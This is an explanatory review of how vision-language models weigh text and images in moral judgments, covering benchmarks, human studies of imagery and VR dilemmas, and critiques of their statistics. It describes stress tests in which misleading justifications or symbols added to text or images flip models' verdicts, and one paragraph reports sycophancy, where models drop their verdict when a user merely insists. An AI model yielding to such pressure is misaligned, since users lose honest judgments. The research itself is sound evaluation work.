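# Text and image shortcuts in the moral judgments of multimodal models, and whether training can separate them

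## The question and the terms it needs

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to moderate content and to give advice about what a camera shows, and engineers are building them into household robots and cars. Many of these uses require something close to a moral judgment, such as whether a post is cruel or whether the action a user describes would hurt somebody in the photograph. The evidence for such a judgment may be in the words, in the picture, or in how the two fit together. But a model can also base its judgment on an alarming phrase or a striking object alone, regardless of the rest of the evidence. Researchers have begun to measure how often that happens and to look for training methods that prevent it.

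### How a picture reaches a language model

Most VLMs are language models with a visual front end. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image encoder, a separate neural network, divides a picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A small connecting network then converts the encoder's vectors into the format the language model uses for words. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, uses this arrangement (Qwen, 2025). Its connector has two layers and compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single visual token.

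From that point on the language model handles picture and words alike. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the probability of an answer *a*, given an image *x* and a question *q*, as

p(*a* | *x*, *q*) = f(*a* | [Z; emb(*q*)])

where Z is the row of converted image vectors, emb(*q*) is the row of word vectors for the question, the semicolon joins the two rows end to end, and f is the language model. The language model itself need not change at all for this to work. Lee and colleagues trained only a connector of about 50 million parameters (adjustable weights), left a text-only model of 743 billion parameters untouched, and still got it to answer questions about images. Qwen's procedure goes further. It trains the connector alone at first, then all three parts together on a mixture of image-text and text-only data.

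The picture usually comes before the request in the prompt, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the visual tokens carry no information about the request. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on two models by swapping the request and finding the visual tokens' internal states exactly unchanged. The model's internal state can first reflect both the picture and the whole request at the last token of the prompt.

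A language model that acquires vision in this way keeps what it learned from text, and it often favours an answer before taking the image into account. Researchers measure this tendency, called the language prior, by asking the same questions without the images. Lee and colleagues did so on MMMU-Pro, a hard test of questions about images, where random guessing would score 12.2%. Their model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, so it kept about three quarters of its score. A test that gives the model only the text or only the image is called a unimodal baseline. *MMGist* (2026) attributes such results to some questions having only one plausible answer as worded, and to others testing general knowledge that doesn't depend on the image. Moral scenarios seem prone to both problems, since a verb such as "cheats" or "steals" nearly states the verdict.

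Alignment training, which is meant to bring a model's behaviour into line with human preferences and values, also began with text. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare candidate answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) credit such techniques with success on written moral material but call their transfer to images an open question. Versions for images are newer, and a survey from March 2025, *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), describes itself as the first systematic one on the subject. One reason for the lag is that preferences about images are expensive to collect, whether from people or from large models, as *DA-DPO* (2026) notes. The paper also describes a risk that training on such data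 fits the signals in the language and neglects the image. A VLM may thus respond to a morally loaded photograph with dispositions it acquired largely from text.

### What a moral judgment task looks like

The simplest task is to give a binary verdict. In *MORALISE*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a model one of 2,481 items based on real photographs and ask it to choose between "not morally wrong" and "morally wrong". They also ask it to name the norm at stake, using definitions of 13 norms, such as fairness, loyalty and liberty, and a further option for cases in which nothing is wrong. They score both the model's single best choice and its full list of violated norms.

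*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gets a finer answer by using ratings from 1 (morally unacceptable) to 5 (morally acceptable). It pairs each image with several written actions, so the ratings also rank the actions within a scene. Other researchers pose dilemmas. Yang and colleagues, for example, record whether a model would take an action that sacrifices some lives to save others. *MM-MoralBench* (2024) tests models on moral judgment, classifying the violation and choosing a response.

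The choice of task limits what a researcher can find. If a frightening detail in the background lowers a model's rating of an action from 4 to 3 on the five-point scale, its binary verdict may well stay the same, so a researcher who collected only verdicts would miss the effect. Asking the model to name the norm can show that it answered "wrong" for an irrelevant reason. But a model can also pick the right norm just from the wording, and in all of these formats, a researcher can't tell from the answer alone which input produced it.

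In this research, "correct" means agreeing with a dataset's human annotators. For MORALISE, three of the study's authors and nine doctoral-level researchers labelled every candidate item, and an item was kept only if at least ten of the twelve agreed. Eight outside volunteers then did the same task, and their majority vote matched the labels 94.1% of the time. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels are clear, but do not claim that they capture universal morality. Park and colleagues say much the same of their own ratings, which come from English speakers in the United States and Britain. A model that disagrees with such labels may have used a shortcut, or it may have weighed all the evidence and reached a judgment closer to another community's view. The score does not distinguish the two. The MORALISE filter removes much of this ambiguity, but it also excludes the cases people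 disagree about.

### Shortcuts and legitimate evidence

One item in MORALISE describes a job candidate who lies about their skills in an interview. The text alone is enough to judge the lie, so a model that ignores the accompanying photograph of two people at a desk makes no mistake. Lin and colleagues call this kind of violation text-centric because the text mainly conveys it. In their image-centric items, the model receives a picture and the question, with no written description of the scene.

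*Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) takes its title from a contrasting example. A model that relies only on the text will approve of reading, but approval is wrong if the picture shows the reader driving a moving car. The model has then used a *modality shortcut*, a rule that reaches the verdict from one modality (one channel of input, text or image) when the right verdict depends on the other or on both. The model also ignored the picture in the interview case, but there it could legitimately rely on the text. We can't tell legitimate reliance from a shortcut by the model's behaviour alone, so we have to know what the item requires.

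Park and colleagues give a subtler example, in which a person who feels overheated accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. To the researchers, the text alone sounds risky, since people learn early not to drink from a stranger's open bottle. The picture shows somebody visibly suffering from the heat, an older adult who looks concerned, and a public place in daylight. The annotators, who rated the action only with the picture in view, judged it neutral and reported that both the text and the image had shaped their judgment. The picture makes the action seem less risky, but not admirable. In a second action written for the same picture, someone pressures another person to drink from an opened bottle, which is plainly harmful from the text alone. A model with a crude rule such as "opened bottle, therefore danger" would correctly condemn the second action, but the same rule would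 make it wrongly condemn the first.

Shortcuts can also start from the picture. Zhang and colleagues, who study safety rather than morality, give the example of a user who shows a photograph of a dish of food and wants either a description of it or advice on serving it.

| | Fresh food in the picture | Spoiled food in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe this dish" | harmless | harmless |
| "How do I serve this dish?" | harmless | harmful |

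A model that uses only the picture, and objects whenever the food is spoiled, will refuse a harmless request for a description. A model that uses only the words will treat the two serving requests alike, although only one of them is dangerous. Yet the rules "object to spoiled food", "object to serving" and "never object" each give the right answer in three of the four cases. A model can therefore score 75% on these cases without ever combining the picture and the words.

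The two cells in the bottom row of the table form a *counterfactual pair*, meaning that they differ in only one modality and have different correct verdicts. Here only the picture differs, so no rule based on the text alone can get both right. The harm in the last cell is an *interaction*, the part of a judgment left over after adding the separate effects of the text and the image. A picture of spoiled food is harmless when the text only describes it, and a suggestion to serve the food is harmless when the picture shows fresh food. Adding the two effects would therefore predict no harm when the suggestion appears with spoiled food.

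Some items can be judged from either the text or the image. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of how faithfully models describe their own use of text and images, uses four categories: the text suffices, the image suffices, only both together suffice, or either suffices. In a moral case of the last kind, a caption might report that a man is kicking a dog while the photograph shows him doing it, and a model may use either one. Heavy reliance on text across a dataset is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless we know how many items fall into each category.

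The errors also run in more than one direction. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that text usually dominates, so much that a model with one input sometimes does about as well as a model with two. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) found differences between tasks when it set an image and a text in conflict and then made one of them harder to read. On arithmetic problems, five of six models shifted away from degraded text more strongly than from a degraded image. On questions about charts, all six did the opposite. Neither task is a moral one, so the result does not show whether moral verdicts depend more on text or on images, but it is a reason not to assume that a remedy for excessive reliance on text will suit every task or model.

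### Where the question comes from

The question of whether training can correct these habits in moral judgment comes from Lin and colleagues. They labeled each violation in MORALISE as carried by text or by image, and suggest that the labels could help future work to "debias or improve modality-specific moral reasoning", which they did not attempt themselves. Debiasing here means any change to the data, the training objective or the procedure that is meant to reduce reliance on a modality shortcut. Park and colleagues also leave it to others to develop training methods that would tie a model's verdicts to the evidence people used. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) found that simple changes to the input easily changed moral verdicts. It tested some remedies at inference time but left training outside its scope.

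The suggestion is harder to carry out than it sounds, because a label in MORALISE records where the violation lies in an item but not what a model relied on to judge it. The proposal raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

Do cues in a single modality drive the moral verdicts of vision-language models (VLMs)? A low score on image-centric items suggests that they might, but a model may also fail these items because it cannot recognize what the picture shows.

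Can researchers tell a text shortcut from an image shortcut, and can they tell either one from legitimate reliance on one modality? The bottle and the interview call for different treatment, but a test that counts only right and wrong answers may not show the difference.

Has any training method removed such shortcuts without also discarding legitimate evidence? The last condition matters. A model trained to let the picture soften every alarming sentence would do better on the bottle of water, but it might also excuse the lying job candidate because the interview room looks friendly.

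## How people's moral judgments change when a picture is added

To judge whether a model gives a picture too much or too little weight, researchers need to know roughly how much weight people give it. They can ask people what they relied on, or they can compare the judgments people make with and without the picture. MM-SCALE, the dataset with the opened bottle of water, records what people said they relied on, on a large scale, and the first version of the paper also claimed to have made the comparison. Psychologists have run more direct comparisons, though mostly with imagined or simulated scenes rather than photographs.

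### What the MM-SCALE annotators did

Park and colleagues started from Commonsense NormBank, a text-only collection of everyday situations with moral labels. They had a language model discard situations too abstract to depict, such as feeling proud of an accomplishment, and generated pictures of the rest with Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 3. After cleaning, they kept 8,444 of 10,186 images. The dataset pairs these images with 21,977 written actions. For example, one picture is paired with "owning up to and returning what was stolen" and with letting back in someone who has stolen from you before.

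Three online workers rated each action on the five-point scale with the image in view. They also reported what had helped them decide, and their answers were recorded as a *modality-grounding label*. "Text" meant that the written action was enough to decide, "image" that they needed the picture to interpret the action, and "both" that they based their judgment on the two together. The dataset includes the average rating and the majority label for each item.

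The interface also compared each worker's rating with a VLM's. If the two differed by a point or more, it asked the worker to confirm the rating and the label. If they were closer, it invited the worker to write another action for the same picture. The VLM could not overwrite anything, and its influence on the ratings seems small, since workers changed their rating on only 366 of the 5,284 items they reconfirmed. Its influence on which new actions workers wrote is harder to judge, because Park and colleagues did not repeat the process with a different model.

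The final labels are "text" for 4,027 actions (18%), "image" for 10,309 (47%) and "both" for 7,641 (35%). People therefore reported that the picture mattered in about four cases out of five. We can't infer from this how often pictures matter in general, because the researchers had selected situations that a picture could show and, in the task's title, asked workers to rate the actions "Given the Image as Setting".

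To measure how far the workers agreed with each other, Park and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement the researchers observed, and D_e is the disagreement they would expect from shuffling the same answers at random among the items. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For the ratings, a 1 against a 5 counts as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5, while for the labels all mismatches count the same.

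Alpha was 0.74 for the ratings and 0.71 for the labels. If two workers chose labels at random in the proportions above, they would disagree about 63% of the time. An alpha of 0.71 means that the actual workers disagreed 29% as often, or about 18% of the time.

Park and colleagues report a respectable alpha of 0.71, but they also report agreement of 82% on text-grounded items and only 61% on image-grounded ones. These figures are hard to reconcile, because image-grounded items make up almost half the dataset, and even perfect agreement on the "both" items would not bring the overall rate up to what an alpha of 0.71 requires. The figures may come from different subsets or from different ways of counting agreement. Either way, the labels look least reliable on items where the picture supposedly decided the judgment. This may be partly because workers always need the text to know which action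 to judge, which can make "image" and "both" hard to tell apart.

### Whether the pictures changed the ratings

The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that the images had shifted people's moral judgments. It compared the new ratings with the original labels in the text-only source and found that 68.1% diverged. Of the diverging items, 78% had the label "image" or "both". That share alone does not show that the pictures were responsible, because it depends on how many items had those labels in the first place.

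The answer was about 79%. By Bayes' rule, the share of image-dependent items among those that changed is

P(image or both | changed) = P(changed | image or both) × P(image or both) / P(changed)

If a rating is equally likely to change whatever its label, the first term on the right equals the denominator. The two cancel, which leaves the share of image-dependent items in the whole dataset. A figure of 78% is then just what we would expect if the label had nothing to do with the change. The first version's own table pointed the same way, since about 18% of ratings stayed the same in each of the three groups. (It also implies that about 82% of ratings changed, which doesn't match the 68.1% unless the two figures define a change differently.)

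The text-grounded items are a rough control group. Workers said the wording alone had settled their judgment of these actions, so the picture should have had little effect. Yet ratings for these items moved away from the source labels about as often as ratings for the other items. Something other than the picture must be able to produce shifts at this rate.

One likely cause of the change is that the source labels came from different people using a different scale. Comparing them with the new ratings requires a rule for which ratings out of five match a source label, and a different rule would give a different rate of change. Two groups of raters would also disagree on many items even if neither saw a picture.

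In the revised version, Park and colleagues find that ratings moved up, moved down or stayed the same at broadly similar rates across the three labels. They now use the comparison only descriptively, and treat the label and the shift as measuring different things. The pictures may still have had an effect, perhaps a large one on some items, but this comparison cannot isolate it. A proper test would randomly assign raters from one pool to see an action with or without its picture, all using the same scale, but MM-SCALE has no raters who saw only the text.

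The modality-grounding labels still hold after this correction, but they record only what people believe influenced them. Three workers can agree that the picture mattered because they share a view of what ought to matter, even if their ratings would have been the same without it. The instructions also told workers to rely on the text when an image was unclear, so some "text" labels may reflect a poor picture rather than a decisive sentence. This makes the text-grounded items a less clean control group.

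### Norms that a picture overturns

For NormLens, Han and colleagues looked for actions that are normally fine but become wrong in a particular scene, such as reading while driving. They asked ChatGPT to invent such actions, each with a context that would make it wrong, and used further prompts to filter out the failures. They then searched a large collection for photographs whose descriptions resembled the context. Five people judged each pairing of action and photograph as wrong, okay or impossible to perform, and explained why. Another worker reviewed each explanation, and the researchers dropped the judgments whose explanations made no sense to the reviewer.

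Every combination had passed a filter meant to keep only actions that were wrong in context, but people often disagreed with its results. The annotators were unanimous on 934 situations, calling 187 wrong, 350 okay and 397 impossible. On another 1,049 they split between two of the three answers, including 322 where they split between wrong and okay. So a picture can clearly overturn a norm, but the annotators agreed that it had in only a fifth of the unanimous cases, even though the researchers had looked for such cases. Some of the pictures probably failed to show the intended context, and people may also tolerate more than ChatGPT predicted.

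The researchers also gave language models the action without the picture and checked how often their answers matched the unanimous verdicts. GPT-4 scored 43.2%, where random guessing scores 33.3%. When they added a written description of the picture, produced by a separate VLM, GPT-4's score rose to 74.7%. People's judgments of these items are therefore hard to predict from the action's wording alone, and much easier to predict with a description of the picture. Some of that gain must come from recognizing impossible actions, which depends more on understanding the physical scene than on moral judgment. Like MM-SCALE, NormLens did not ask its annotators to judge the action alone. Its design reasonably assumed that actions such as reading a book are normally acceptable.

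### Imagined scenes and simulated ones

In both datasets, the picture can add facts. Moral psychologists have asked whether seeing a scene also changes people's judgments when the facts stay the same. They mostly use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, a participant can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man. Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one for five "utilitarian" and the refusal "deontological", after the ethical theories that typically recommend them.

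In *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* (2012), Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene proposed that mental images make people more likely to reject harming one person to save several others. Greene explained in a KAZU radio report (2012) that people who hear about an event may picture it and then respond emotionally to the picture.

The first of their three experiments compared people with different cognitive strengths. Fifty-one participants matched shapes from memory, matched verbal descriptions of shapes, and rated seven dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. Those who did relatively better with shapes than with words were less willing to accept the killing (a correlation of −0.37). This correlation could have other causes, so the second experiment, with 43 participants, interfered with visual imagery directly. While considering each dilemma, people had to track a rapid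 series of shapes, a series of shape names, or nothing. Acceptance of the killing averaged 0.55 on a logarithmic scale when they tracked shapes, compared with 0.47 for names and 0.46 for no task. Interfering with visual imagery thus made people somewhat more utilitarian, while interfering with verbal memory had no detectable effect.

In the third experiment, 370 people reported what they had pictured. In the footbridge case, they pictured the man on the bridge more vividly than the five on the track, averaging 2.8 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant equal vividness. In the switch case, the average was 3.8, not reliably different from 4. The difference in imagery accounted for part of the difference in moral judgment between the two dilemmas, but most of that difference remained unexplained.

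Amit and Greene did not show participants a picture of the events. Studies in virtual reality (VR), where participants see and hear the scene through a headset or on a screen, have usually found that people become more willing to sacrifice the individual. We might expect the opposite if an actual picture works like a mental one.

Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, randomly assigned 40 people to experience the footbridge dilemma in a virtual reality headset or read it as text. In the headset, 70% pushed the man. Of those who read the text, 20% called pushing him morally acceptable and 10% said they would do it. The groups differed in more than the medium. The headset group had to act, using a joystick, while the text group only answered questions. The headset group also heard a voice suggest pushing the man and the people on the track shout for help.

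*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) collects results from 29 papers. The table shows the share of utilitarian answers in some of the comparisons it lists, including the one by Francis and colleagues.

| Dilemma | Participants | What the study compared | Text | VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 40 | judging in text, acting in VR | 20% | 70% |
| Footbridge | 40 | judging in text, acting in VR | 41% | 54% |
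| Footbridge | 82 | judging in text, acting in VR | 18% | 53% |
| Footbridge | 107 | text and VR | 31% | 43% |
| Switch and footbridge | 60 | text and VR | 18% | 36% |
| Switch | 40 | text and VR | 76% | 95% |
| Switch | 60 | text and VR | 77% | 82% |

The gap runs in the same direction in every row, but the two largest gaps come from studies that compared acting with judging, so part of the apparent effect of the medium may come from having to act. The smallest gap, in the last row, is a difference of only one or two people. Pucci and Gagliardi also list two driving studies, with 85 and 93 participants, that varied the realism of the scene and the use of VR separately. Neither realism nor VR made much difference to whom people chose to save.

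*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* reports a possible explanation that Patil and colleagues, who ran one of the trolley studies, gave for the utilitarian shift. Their simulation showed the trolley running over the virtual people, which may have drawn attention from the act to its outcome. If so, the VR results and the imagery results are compatible. People who read about the footbridge tend to picture the man they would push, while people in the simulation can hardly overlook the five who are about to die. On this account, a picture's effect on moral judgment depends on whose harm it makes vivid. This is a plausible reading of the mixed findings, but none of these studies tested it by showing only the man or only the five.

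Even visual details with no bearing on the case may affect moral judgments. Zarkadi and Schnall (2012) found in two experiments that black-and-white visual patterns made moral judgments more extreme, apparently by suggesting a contrast between right and wrong. Psychology findings about such incidental cues have often failed to replicate, so this result is only tentative evidence.

### Whether verdicts should match across media

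People may judge a case differently when they see it than when they read about it. In the results from Francis and colleagues, four in five readers rejected pushing the man, but seven in ten headset users pushed him. An engineer might want a VLM to give the same verdict in both formats, since a model whose verdict changes looks unreliable. Taken at face value, though, these results mean that any single verdict would contradict the majority in one of the formats.

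One defence of the demand for consistency is that people's inconsistency is a flaw that models need not copy. If two presentations convey the same facts, a difference in verdict comes from vividness or attention, and neither changes what is right. Greene (2014) argues more broadly in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* that learning how moral intuitions arise can help us decide which to trust. He thinks the psychology favours some forms of consequentialism, theories that judge acts by their outcomes. A defender of individual rights could accept the psychology but draw the opposite conclusion, because picturing the man on the bridge may make people take seriously what pushing him involves.

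The argument against requiring the same judgment from text and pictures is that the two rarely convey the same facts. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in simulated traffic, points out that written dilemmas leave out situational cues that matter in real life, and readers fill the gaps differently. Small changes of wording can also alter the answers, so text is not a neutral standard for measuring how much a picture distorts judgment. Pictures also leave things out. Amit and Greene note that someone who sees one person punch another can tell that the harm is deliberate, but not whether the aim is revenge or to restrain a violent criminal.

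Each position seems right about some cases. If a photograph reveals that someone reading a book is also driving, the verdict should change, and training a model to ignore the difference would make it worse. The case for a constant verdict is much stronger when the photograph only makes a fully described victim more vivid, although a model trained to keep its verdict constant may agree less with people who saw the photograph. Before using identical verdicts as a training target, researchers would have to establish which facts each version conveys. Human ratings alone won't show this, because a rating given with the picture reflects both new facts and vividness.

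## Tests that place a moral cue in the text or in the image

Researchers can test how a VLM weighs words and pictures by controlling where the moral cue appears. Some put the decisive evidence in only the text or only the image and check whether models find it. Others add a detail that should not affect the verdict, such as a tick mark in the corner of a photograph, and check whether it does. If the verdict changes, the model must have registered the tick mark or at least some change in the image.

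### Decisive evidence in MORALISE

Lin and colleagues sorted the 13 norms in MORALISE into three domains: personal matters such as honesty, dealings between people such as fairness and loyalty, and social rules such as obeying legitimate authority. They collected photographs from sites such as Pinterest and Reddit, rejected any that might be AI-generated, and gathered at least 50 items per norm for each modality. Roughly half of the items show no violation, so a model that condemned everything would be right about half the time.

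The study covered 19 models, none released after April 2025. The three proprietary models, all from OpenAI, had an average judgment accuracy of 88.28%, and the 16 open models averaged 83.55%. Scores were much lower when the models had to name the violated norm. The proprietary models named a correct one 66.60% of the time and the open models 42.63%. Some drop is expected because this task has 14 options instead of two.

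Some of the low scores also seem to come from a bias toward one answer option, whatever the text or picture shows. LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, named the right norm for 97% of justice violations but for no more than 20% of any other kind. Justice was option A, so the model was probably choosing A almost regardless of the item. Lin and colleagues conclude that models recognize common norms such as harm and justice more easily than others, but biases like this one account for part of the difference.

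Lin and colleagues also report, in a chart, that models are more accurate and their scores vary less on text-centric items than on image-centric ones. The accompanying table of judgment accuracy prints the text-centric results under both headings, as it did in the version released in 2025, so the image-centric figures are missing. We can recover them by subtracting each model's text-centric results from its overall results. The published percentages imply 1,289 text-centric and 1,192 image-centric items, which add up to the full 2,481.

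On this calculation, the 19 models average 89.5% on text-centric items (range 77% to 93%) and 78.6% on image-centric ones (range 53% to 87%). Every model does better on the text-centric items. The table shows some of the scores.

| Model | Text-centric items | Image-centric items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 83% |
| o4-mini | 93% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 91% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 84% | 75% |
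| InternVL3 (38 billion) | 93% | 82% |
| InternVL3 (8 billion) | 91% | 80% |
| InternVL3 (2 billion) | 90% | 65% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 77% | 53% |

### Failing to see and ignoring what is seen

Lin and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models treat language as their main source of moral information. That may be true, but this comparison can't establish it. The image-centric items have no written scenario, so they serve as an image-only baseline and don't show what a model would do if a caption suggested the opposite judgment from the image.

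A model that favoured one answer based only on the wording of the question would score about 50%. LLaVA-1.5 scores slightly higher, at 53%. Most of the other models score well above 50%, so they must be getting some moral information from the photographs.

The results for models of different sizes suggest that much of the problem is visual understanding. The smallest InternVL3 model does almost as well as the largest on text-centric items, but 17 points worse on image-centric ones. A small model may have learned the norms from text and still be unable to work out what is happening in a photograph. We can't be sure, because larger models also differ from smaller ones in how well they reason about what they see. Researchers could check this directly by having the model describe each scene first, then comparing its verdicts on the scenes it described correctly.

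The two halves also contain different scenes, and some norms are much harder to photograph than others. One text-centric item about reciprocity, the norm of returning favours, describes a neighbour who received help and then ignored later requests. A single photograph can hardly show both events. The same subtraction puts GPT-4o's accuracy on reciprocity at 97% for text and 68% for images. For liberty, the norm against coercing people, accuracy is higher on images (90%) than on text (65%). The same is true of sanctity, which covers contamination and vulgarity, at 85% for images and 71% for text. Differences between the scenes could explain these reversals, which are hard to attribute to a general preference for language.

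The outside volunteers' score of 94.1% combines both halves, so it doesn't show whether people also do worse on the photographs. If they do, some of the models' gap would reflect the difficulty of the items rather than a fault in the models.

Lin and colleagues ran one experiment that does vary the modality while holding the scenario fixed. They took the text-centric items, removed the photographs, and asked three OpenAI models to name the violated norms. Without the photographs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini improved by roughly 7 to 12 points, while o4-mini fell by 0.7. (The starting scores printed for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini appear to be swapped when compared with the paper's other tables, but both models improve whichever way we pair the numbers.)

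This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models ignore pictures. If GPT-4o had judged these items from the words alone, removing the photographs would have changed nothing. Lin and colleagues suggest that the photographs may have distracted the models from a violation that the text made clear. That would be a shortcut from the image. However, the score seems to cover only items that contain a violation. A model that became more likely to find fault without the photograph would also improve on this measure, but it would wrongly condemn more of the innocent items. Results for the innocent items are needed to rule this out.

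The models tested in MORALISE were worse at judging its photographs than its sentences, and photographs sometimes changed their answers even when the text was enough to make the judgment. These results do not establish which modality a model favours. To test that, researchers need to present the same content in both, as other studies have done with matched text, caption and image versions of a dilemma.

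### Printed dialogue in MM-MoralBench

*MM-MoralBench* uses generated images, which gave its researchers more control over their content. They started from 116 short descriptions of moral violations that psychologists had developed for research on people. GPT-4o wrote ten versions of each, with different characters and places, giving 1,160 scenarios. An image generator drew the setting and characters, and the researchers added a speech bubble with a line for the main character. Three annotators voted on the best combination of image and line for each scenario.

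All of these scenarios involve violations, so the researchers made acceptable versions for the judgment task by replacing the line in the speech bubble with a harmless one and leaving the drawing unchanged. The two versions in each counterfactual pair differ only in their printed words, so a model that read only the speech bubble could in principle judge both correctly.

So the text does reveal the verdict in this task, even though the model receives it as part of an image. This makes the benchmark a poor test of whether models can find moral evidence in a visual scene. The researchers sensibly chose speech bubbles because lies, insults and bad intentions are difficult to draw. In MORALISE, however, the photograph itself has to convey what is wrong, so a high score on one benchmark need not carry over to the other.

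The task was difficult for models. The 38-billion-parameter InternVL3 model gave the right verdict 66.5% of the time, compared with nearly 88% on MORALISE overall. Some errors may come from misreading the words, and others from failing to infer what a line of dialogue implies about the speaker's behaviour. A model might also treat harmless lines as signs of wrongdoing. Giving models the dialogue as ordinary text, with and without the drawing, would help to separate these explanations.

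Lin and colleagues point out that generated images can also contain artifacts and visual regularities that real photographs lack. A model might pick up on these without understanding the scene. In the judgment task of *MM-MoralBench*, the shared drawing protects against this because any artifact in it appears with both verdicts. Real photographs are closer to what a deployed model would see, but researchers can't easily change one morally relevant detail in them while keeping everything else fixed.

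### Cues that should not change the verdict

*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (January 2026) takes items that models have already judged and adds a cue meant to leave the right verdict unchanged. It tests 23 models from the Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and Gemma families on a 2,566-item version of MORALISE. The main measure is the *flip rate*, the share of verdicts that change when the cue is added. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random variation between runs should not produce flips.

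One cue is a misleading justification, a short piece of background that makes a wrong action look acceptable or an innocent one look wrong. The researchers either gave it as ordinary text or printed it on the picture. Another cue is a tick or a cross in the bottom right corner of the picture. The table gives the average flip rates across the 23 models for the three moral domains.

| Cue | Personal | Interpersonal | Societal |
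|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading justification, as text | 40.7% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| Same justification, printed in the image | 22.8% | 24.7% | 26.5% |
| Tick or cross in the image | 11.6% | 12.9% | 13.0% |

The paper concludes that models are more vulnerable to text than to images, but this is based partly on manipulations that have no visual counterpart. The first two rows give the closest comparison, since they use the same justification and differ only in whether it appears in the text or in the image. In all 23 models, the justification flipped more verdicts when it appeared in the text, about 1.7 times as many on average.

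Both versions use words, so a model that changes its verdict after reading a justification printed in the image is still responding to language. The comparison therefore tests the effect of the channel more than the effect of the kind of evidence. The tick and the cross are closer to purely visual cues, but unlike the written justifications, they give no reason for the verdict they suggest. Their lower flip rates therefore don't show that visual evidence is weaker in general.

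Printed words may have a weaker effect because a model fails to read them, or because it reads them but gives them less weight, perhaps because words in a photograph look like part of the scene rather than information from the user. The paper suggests that poor vision explains why some of the older models look robust. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters is the clearest case. The justification flipped 37–43% of its verdicts when given as text but only 3–5% when printed in the image, and the symbols flipped about 2%. The model also did little better than guessing on the image-centric half of MORALISE, so its stability is probably due more to missing the cue than to firm moral judgment.

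Without the five LLaVA models, the average flip rates rise to 44–48% for justifications given as text and 27–31% for printed ones. A large gap remains, so the LLaVA family's poor vision can't fully explain the difference. Printed justifications flipped 26–31% of the verdicts of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, so it could evidently read at least some of them, but the symbols flipped only 7–8%. It may have noticed the symbols and rightly disregarded them. A low flip rate is therefore much stronger evidence that a model resists a cue if the model has shown it can see that cue.

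Whether a flip is a mistake depends on the cue. A tick in the corner carries no information about who did what to whom, so it is hard to see how it could justify a new verdict. A justification does add information, at least if the model treats it as true. For example, in one MORALISE situation a man has locked a dog in a car on a hot day, and many people would judge him less harshly if the text added that the air conditioning was running. The justifications were meant to leave the moral facts unchanged, and the study still uses the original labels as the standard, but people who saw the added background might have changed some verdicts too. The flip rates of 41–45% are therefore an upper estimate of how often the justification misled the models.

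The 12–13% for symbols is easier to interpret, but it lacks one control. The study compares marked images with unmarked ones, so some verdicts may have changed simply because something was added near the edge of the picture. Adding a plain circle in the same place would show how many. Dividing the flip rates by MORALISE's modality labels would also help. The paper groups them by moral topic and domain, which doesn't show whether a written justification changes verdicts more often when the evidence against it is visual. In an image-centric item, the justification is the only description of the situation in words and contradicts the photograph, whereas in a text-centric item it conflicts with another sentence.

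The study also found a related weakness, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with the user. Many models abandoned their verdict when the user simply insisted that it was wrong, and in the Qwen and Gemma families the larger models were often more compliant than the smaller ones. The user's insistence adds social pressure without changing the evidence in the text or the picture, so a remedy for modality shortcuts would not necessarily reduce sycophancy.

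### Unrelated stories and pictures

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses material that, unlike a misleading justification, has nothing to do with the action the model has to judge. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful.

The researchers chose 30 short stories and 30 images from collections that people had rated for pleasantness. Each set contained ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative items. A negative story might describe a foul smell, and a negative image might show garbage. They left out extreme material, such as a death in the family, because it might reasonably excuse someone from their usual duties. They also excluded images of people and animals.

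In the main test, the model read a short scenario and chose between two actions. Some scenarios were clear, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and in others both actions broke some moral rule. Shaw and colleagues looked at pairs in which one action follows a given rule and the other violates it, and calculated

M = p(follow) / (p(follow) + p(violate))

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each action. M is 1 if the model puts all its weight on the action that follows the rule, and 0.5 if it has no preference. They averaged over both orders of the answers, so that a habit of choosing the first option would not distort the result.

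Negative stories generally lowered M. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, where the average on the clear scenarios fell by more than 30 points. The paper's headline claim is based on this figure, which compares negative stories with no story. Positive and neutral stories also lowered M in this model. Compared with neutral stories, negative stories lowered M on the clear scenarios by somewhat over 10 points at most. Most of the 30-point drop therefore came from having any irrelevant story in the prompt, and a smaller part came from the story being unpleasant.

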